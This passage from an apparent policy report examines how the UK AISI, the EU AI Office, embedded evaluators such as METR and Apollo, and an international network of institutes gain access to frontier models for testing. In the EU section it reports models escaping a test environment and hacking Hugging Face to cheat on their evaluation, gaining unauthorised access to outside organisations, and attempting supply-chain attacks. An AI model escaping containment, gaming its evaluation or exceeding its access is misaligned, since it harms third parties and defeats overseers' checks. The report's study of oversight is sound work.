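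Earlier promises did not protect the institute either. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. The 2026 request came from the White House, which bypassed the testers who had made that agreement. Any forum that depends on cooperation between technical agencies runs the same risk.

In the meantime, on 28 September, AISI published results from simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By 10 November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so the reversal had a practical effect, at least at OpenAI.

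### A legal power or a different role

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation, and the British government has not announced any. On 12 October Narayan was due to say that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But as Butcher describes them, the amendments he was preparing would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches and would not give AISI a right to access models. Also on 12 October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and prefers to help the industry agree on good practice that could later become formal standards.

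Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of offering a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would help if a developer lost interest in cooperating, and it would give the institute a firmer basis for requesting versions without safeguards. It would have helped much less in September. A company caught between a British duty to share a model and an American request to withhold it would probably obey the government with more power over it, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the American one. If Washington used export controls, as it did in June, the company could not legally share the model with AISI without an American licence. The company could also launch the model late in Britain, or not at all.

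Compulsion could also lead developers to share less. They currently give AISI more than a statute would probably specify, including help with switching off filters and with the investigation after the July incident. If compelled, they might share only what the law lists. This objection seems to me weaker than the American one, because voluntary cooperation could continue while a legal power was held in reserve, but it may partly explain the institute's reluctance.

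Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI reduce its dependence on early access. It could help build a British industry of private evaluators by developing Inspect into a common standard and defining what the government should require when it buys evaluation services. It could also do more research on ways to check what AI developers are doing (verification) and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think an institute outside the two AI superpowers, the United States and China, is well placed to act as an honest broker on such technical questions.

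Little of that work requires an unreleased model, so an American request could not stop it. But that work could not have produced the Zero Energy result, for which AISI needed early access to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The paper accepts that the broader role would need a political decision and warns against spreading the technical staff too thin.

The institute's best protection may be that it is useful to the Americans. CAISI is much smaller than the institute, American evaluators already use Inspect, and OpenAI benefits when a government body with no stake in its sales confirms its risk ratings. These are good reasons for Washington to continue the arrangement, although they applied equally in September.

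## The European Union's AI Office and its search for access to Mythos

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only multinational body with the legal right to make a developer hand over a model for testing. The EU's AI Act gives it this right, which Britain's testers lack, but the office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Until then European officials could only ask for the model, and they seem to have kept asking after that date.

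### The power to demand a model

The Commission would normally start by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can ask for the documents that developers must draw up and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The office must consult the AI Board of member-state representatives but does not need its consent, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*.

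The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission demand extensive access to a model, including its weights, its source code, the servers that host it and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, which covers nearly every level of access a tester could want. The regulation does not explicitly mention versions with safeguards turned off. But it bars developers from imposing constraints that materially impede an evaluation, and a model's refusals would do so in a test of dangerous capabilities. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. That could matter in a security test, where the testers' questions may be as sensitive as the model's answers.

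A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* makes refusal an offence in itself, so the Commission need not prove that the model is dangerous. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage, it may order the developer to keep the model off the European market.

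Article 78 sets the rules on secrecy. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they have finished. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This provision could one day let the EU share findings about dangerous capabilities abroad, but it may not cover AISI or CAISI, since neither is a regulator.

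Any outside experts whom the Commission appoints to do the testing have the same duties. The Commission must check their information security before appointing them and consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. All these rules govern conduct, but the EU turned out also to need a secure system on which to run a model like Mythos, and the rules do not provide one.

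The EU's voluntary code of practice adds testing by outsiders whom the developer chooses. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators access, after launch, to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office receives the developer's report on the model, which is much less than the access it could demand under Article 92. The code still has some legal effect, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

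The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, which does not also have to enforce a law, had about that many technical researchers two years earlier. In April, Politico reported that officials in the AI Office thought it was understaffed and too low in the EU's hierarchy to handle a major crisis. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The European Commission also plans to fund a separate European evaluation capacity, but does not expect it to be operating until 2027.

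### Five months of talks about Mythos

For the first eight weeks, Anthropic did not offer the EU access to Mythos. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, but it declined, citing short notice. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reported that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told members there that her staff had talked to Anthropic without getting access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said there more bluntly that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it.

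European governments and banks were also pressing for access. The Next Web listed euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank among those demanding it. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, seeking access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and has no powers over AI developers, so giving it the model would not amount to an inspection by the AI Office.

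Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, and the news became public on 1 June in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

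The EU was not ready to accept the offer. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* noted that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was now to agree terms and build a framework for "secure access to the model". These precautions were sensible after the April leak of Mythos Preview, but they meant that ENISA still had no working access when the American directive of 12 June cut foreigners off from Mythos 5.

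Some early members of Project Glasswing kept Mythos Preview even after the directive, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA had no access, but it was still due to meet Anthropic on 18 June for talks they had arranged before the directive. On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted the controls, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". It promised to "intensify" the discussions, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

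The discussions lasted another ten weeks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said whether ENISA's version has its safeguards on, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency can measure the model's full ability or is only using it to look for flaws in European software.

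| Period in 2026 | What mainly held up access |
|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | Anthropic's choice of recipients, at a time when the AI Office could not yet compel it |
| 1 to 12 June | The terms of access and the EU's lack of a secure way to use the model |
| 12 to 30 June | The American export directive |
| 1 July to 10 September | Continuing American limits on who could have Mythos 5, and unfinished talks on the terms |

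The last period is the hardest to explain. When the export controls ended, Mythos 5 went back only to approved American organisations, so Washington was probably still part of the problem in early July. But by 25 July Britain's AISI had the model back and was running it in its own tests, while ENISA waited another six weeks or so. Either the Americans treated Britain more favourably, or the remaining obstacle was the agreement between Anthropic and the EU. Bloomberg's account, as Techzine relays it, gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

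The Commission has not said whether legal pressure contributed to the final agreement that gave ENISA the model. ENISA got it less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Regnier had threatened in May to use those powers, and Anthropic knew the date, but the company had made its offer two months before they took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives the AI Act too much credit when it treats the episode as an early example of the Act working as designed. The Commission has not said that it demanded either model under Article 92.

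### OpenAI's earlier offer

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, made the offer in writing. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was the first to propose direct access. Anthropic had by then met EU officials four or five times without reaching that stage, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

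The Commission had access to the model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, before the end of May, according to a summary in Ground News' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA later received the model's successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week.

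ENISA was therefore able to use powerful cyber models before the EU had finished its planned secure testing platform, which is due at the end of 2026. The lack of that platform cannot have been an absolute barrier in the talks with Anthropic. But the two companies may have asked for different safeguards, and Anthropic was unusually strict about who could have Mythos.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be generous. LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU waited for Anthropic. A company with that motive can be quick and helpful, but it is still doing the EU a favour, and its interest may fade once its rival has caught up. Although OpenAI was quick, ENISA got GPT-6 Astra after the public did, so its tests could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

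### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request was less simple than its title suggests. Developers whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce those risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she explained that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in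 close dialogue with them.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

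Virkkunen described the requests in October. They covered security (including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

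*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. That would be five or six months after the Hugging Face attack. Since the attack, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even after opening a case, the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing any fine.

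### Whether the Act covers models before release

Both companies could argue that these incidents fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on models not yet put on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test. The developer did not set out to test the model on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was a real company with real systems. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case have to explain why an accident should leave the developer better protected than a deliberate trial would.

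People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be stronger for a model already available to customers in the EU, because the developer's duties would already have begun. Some lawmakers and legal experts would rather settle the matter by amending the Act.

The answer also determines whether the AI Office can insist on pre-release access. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, Article 92 might not apply to a model until its release. The European Commission evidently hopes to evaluate models earlier. Its *EU action plan cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* promises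 to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market, "in line with the AI Act".

A reasonable middle position would be for the Commission to claim the right to test a finished model in the days or weeks before its launch, since the model is no longer a prototype. That would give it about as much time as AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. It would not help with a model like Mythos Preview, which never had a general launch. The Commission could argue that supplying such a model to European organisations puts it on the market, but the developer could reply that a restricted trial is still research. A court might have to decide, and the model would become more outdated in the meantime.

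### What the Commission has obtained so far

The law has let the Commission ask questions that a developer cannot safely ignore. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, the AI Office asked for more, and both companies replied. The threat of a fine may also improve the answers, since a company can be punished if they are incomplete or misleading.

So far, though, the Commission has relied on what the companies tell it. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, so it had not yet demanded either company's model for evaluation. In an open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their evaluation results and use of computing power. They also want the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations,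 fines and removal from the market.

The Commission has not explained why it kept negotiating over Mythos in August instead of demanding access, but its caution is understandable. A first demand would have risked a legal fight over a model that was not on general sale, and winning would have given a small unit one of the world's most capable hacking tools. ENISA got the model through negotiation, but Anthropic helped decide what the agency could do with it.

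A European legal power would have been of as little use against the June directive as a British one. The EU can threaten developers with a greater penalty than Britain can, because it can close a market of 27 countries. But closing that market would cut off European customers without giving the EU's testers access to the model.

The European Commission's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity, which has no legal force, describes access to frontier models as a matter of "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", according to The Record. Under the plan, ENISA and the Commission are to draft a blueprint for access by the end of 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, the blueprint is to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws a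 model that Europe is using.

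## What Anthropic and OpenAI allow outside evaluators to see

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams from private evaluation groups work inside the companies and examine how models are trained and monitored, as well as the finished models. The terms show what a developer will disclose when it can choose who sees the information. A forum that cannot obtain a model could read these evaluators' reports instead.

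### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR is an American non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It would instead show the material to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

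The team's six members use company equipment and have much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes further terms. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It withholds the architecture because METR also works with other developers, a leak would be risky, and the details seldom matter to a risk assessment. The team works under an enforceable contract and is walled off from the rest of METR.

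METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them. METR may then say publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators see less, and those with the narrowest access need its approval to publish.

METR's recent reviews show how much redactions can matter. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) had been low in mid-July, but it attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards. It had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report that described past incidents and how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from those details that some risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested.

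A few weeks later METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had removed confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October.

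METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had. A government can learn about this disagreement from the published review, but it would need the private evidence to judge who was right.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. Anthropic has discussed trying parts of the embedded work with non-profit evaluators that use their own money, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming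 tool. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the company being evaluated. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes narrower agreements. The table draws on that announcement, the evaluators' accounts and the excerpts quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

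| Evaluator | What it is assessing | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Copies of the model saved during the run, training records and monitoring records |
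| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. The other three are closer to outside inspectors.

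Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, though Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

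The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, some of which may be the company's next releases. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but a government relying on the public report would not see the results for those models.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the limits on its work. These terms still improve on the sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

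### Talking to evaluators at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company can question its staff but may not be free to publish their answers. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak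 reported being told that the problem was the way the researcher communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers shared something they should have kept secret. But even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have a reason to be cautious when an evaluator asks an awkward question, and they would probably be more cautious with inspectors from a foreign government.

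### Whether findings can go to governments

Governments can read the evaluators' public reports, but the published terms do not appear to give evaluators a way to share confidential findings with them. Anthropic has said that its arrangement is not a way for other organisations to obtain information about the company or its customers. METR works with Britain's AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, but the information barrier around its team at Anthropic should keep that team's information out of this work.

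OpenAI's 2025 contracts let evaluators disclose confidential information when a law or court order required it. If the new agreements contain a similar clause, a government with legal authority over an evaluator could use it to obtain such information, while a UN or OECD body without such authority could only request it.

Neither company has named a UN, OECD or G7 body among its evaluators. No developer appears to have publicly offered such a body pre-release access.

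### Why developers grant or refuse access

Leaks are a reasonable fear even with a careful evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

METR's precautions are a useful standard for an international body. In February, METR (2026) said it uses six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions, because even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal information.

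AISI could meet this standard with help from Britain's cybersecurity agency. A multilateral body could hire equally careful staff, but its member governments would expect to know what it was doing, and under METR's rules the staff could not even confirm which company's model they had. A developer would also want an enforceable contract. UN bodies are normally immune from suit in national courts, so the developer would need another remedy, such as arbitration.

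Competition between developers makes it more important who sees the evidence. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because other developers could have used it, and a foreign institute may have close ties to its own country's developers. A universal body would include China, whose developers compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. A club could exclude China, but several of its members would still have their own companies to favour.

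However, rivalry can also lead developers to grant more access. OpenAI promised embedded access after Anthropic did, and in May it offered the EU a cyber model while Anthropic was still withholding its own. If one developer gave an international body access, its competitors might be embarrassed to refuse.

Anthropic withholds legally privileged documents even from METR. Any company will hesitate to report its failures to a body that can fine it, so developers have more reason to worry about sharing them with the EU's AI Office than with AISI. A multilateral body with no power to punish would seem safer, unless its member governments could use the findings in their own enforcement. Developers might therefore ask members to promise not to, which some governments would find hard to do.

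Publicity gives developers a reason to cooperate with outside evaluators. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the White House accord it signed in September. Developers benefit from a favourable report by METR or AISI. A favourable report by a UN body might reassure more governments, but an unfavourable one could become a diplomatic issue that the company would have little control over.

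Washington's approval is the one condition that developers cannot waive. The September accord commits its signatories to working with independent auditors or evaluators, so access for METR fits American policy. On 22 September METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Two days later, news broke of the White House request that interrupted AISI's access. Even Britain had to wait. A multilateral body could expect at least as much difficulty, because Washington would have to consider every member with access to the results.

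### Relying on evaluators' reports

These evaluators can find problems that a government testing the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A forum that used the evaluators' reports would also avoid the cost of building test networks and protecting copies of the models.

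But most of the new work concerns misalignment and developers' internal use of models. A government worried about hacking or biological weapons would need evaluators with other skills. A closer match is SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic could still veto or redact the review.

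The reports can also arrive late. METR's November review of Anthropic's July models came out just over 16 weeks after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. METR's pre-release summaries come out sooner but cover less of what happens inside the company.

Independence is harder to measure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's record is better than Gyges's argument suggests, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public. In May METR (2026) found that one of those reports did not adequately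 support its conclusion. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement however good METR's record is.

A forum would also rely on the evaluators' judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions. METR came close to this standard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of the standard.

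A forum could reduce its dependence on the companies by commissioning the evaluators itself. Its members could pay the evaluators from a common fund, choose the questions and have two groups examine the same model. Anthropic may be open to some of this, since it favours pooled or government funding and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

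The developer would still have to give the evaluators access, and would probably still insist on redactions. To check the conclusions, someone on the forum's staff would need to read the evidence that had been redacted. The developer would then have to trust the forum with its secrets after all, and the forum might need an American licence if the evidence included controlled technology.

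## Joint tests by the international network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, is a forum for comparing how its members test AI models. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In its founding statement, the network described its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

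In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The network has published three joint tests, all from before it changed its name. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in these tests and found no later ones.

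| Date | Models | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore and Britain, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some open-weight and some closed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

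### What went wrong in the joint tests

The November 2024 exercise was a trial run with three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The testers knew that at least two of them were probably too easy for the model. They mainly wanted to see what happened when three governments gave the same model the same test.

On school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9%, the American institute at 96.4% and the British institute at 94.8%. The three teams exchanged code and found that their software read the model's answers differently and cut them off at different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Without the shared code, Singapore might have reported that the model was weaker than the other two institutes had found. On a reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British one, largely because the Americans had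 spent longer improving their instructions to the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect on results.

In February 2025 the network's members tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran two models on the prompts, and native speakers from the other institutes checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but doesn't identify which model got which score. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English.

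The automated grader, itself a language model, disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning, even if harmful advice followed. Translation could also make a question invalid. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

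Britain led a separate hacking test of Mistral Large. The test used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and an internal benchmark supplied by France, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France's benchmark is probably the most sensitive contribution any member is known to have made to the exercises, but it was a testing tool, not a test result.

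The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, which tested models as agents that use software tools to complete tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one.

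These figures include failures that were not dangerous, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation. The two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

In the hacking tests, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The two published accounts also disagree about which model did worse when the testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues report that it was Model E, an open-weight model, while UK AISI's summary says it was Model F. Neither account names the models, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to see which is right.

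Doubling the models' allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that more capable models might behave differently, and Mythos Preview did, as it kept improving up to the institute's much higher cap. Lessons about testing methods learned on weak models can therefore go out of date almost as fast as the test results.

There is no sign that the network obtained any of these models before release. Governments could download Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 themselves. The closed models in the July exercise are unnamed, but Seah and colleagues mention no early access and say model capabilities were not their main concern. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise gives the main aim as "improving testing methods, not ranking models".

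### The American and British tests of unreleased models

In the autumn of 2024, the American and British institutes, both members of the network, were also testing closed models before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published the Sonnet results on 19 November, the day before the network's first meeting began.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then interpreted the results together. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch. The US institute found that Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best existing model in the comparison. The UK institute used 47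 challenges, 32 of them private. Both institutes got past the safeguards they were given, the US institute in most cases and the UK institute routinely.

The o1 test in December was similar but did not assess safeguards. The model solved 45% of the Americans' hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other American bodies helped. The testers had an early version of o1 that handled tools badly and lacked some of the protections planned for release, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

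That report and its public summary give different figures for one British result. In the report, o1 and the best comparison model both score 46% on a set of fairly basic hacking tasks. In the summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 scores only 36%. A government that read only the summary would have thought o1 was weaker than an existing model.

The two institutes shared work on unreleased closed models, which the network as a whole has not done in any published exercise. Each already had permission to test the models under its own agreements with the developers. They could therefore compare findings without exposing the models to anyone new.

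The other eight members could read the public reports, but Britain did not publish its biology findings for either model. The Americans may well have seen them, because the two teams worked closely together. Neither public summary mentions sharing them with the rest of the network.

### What the members have agreed on

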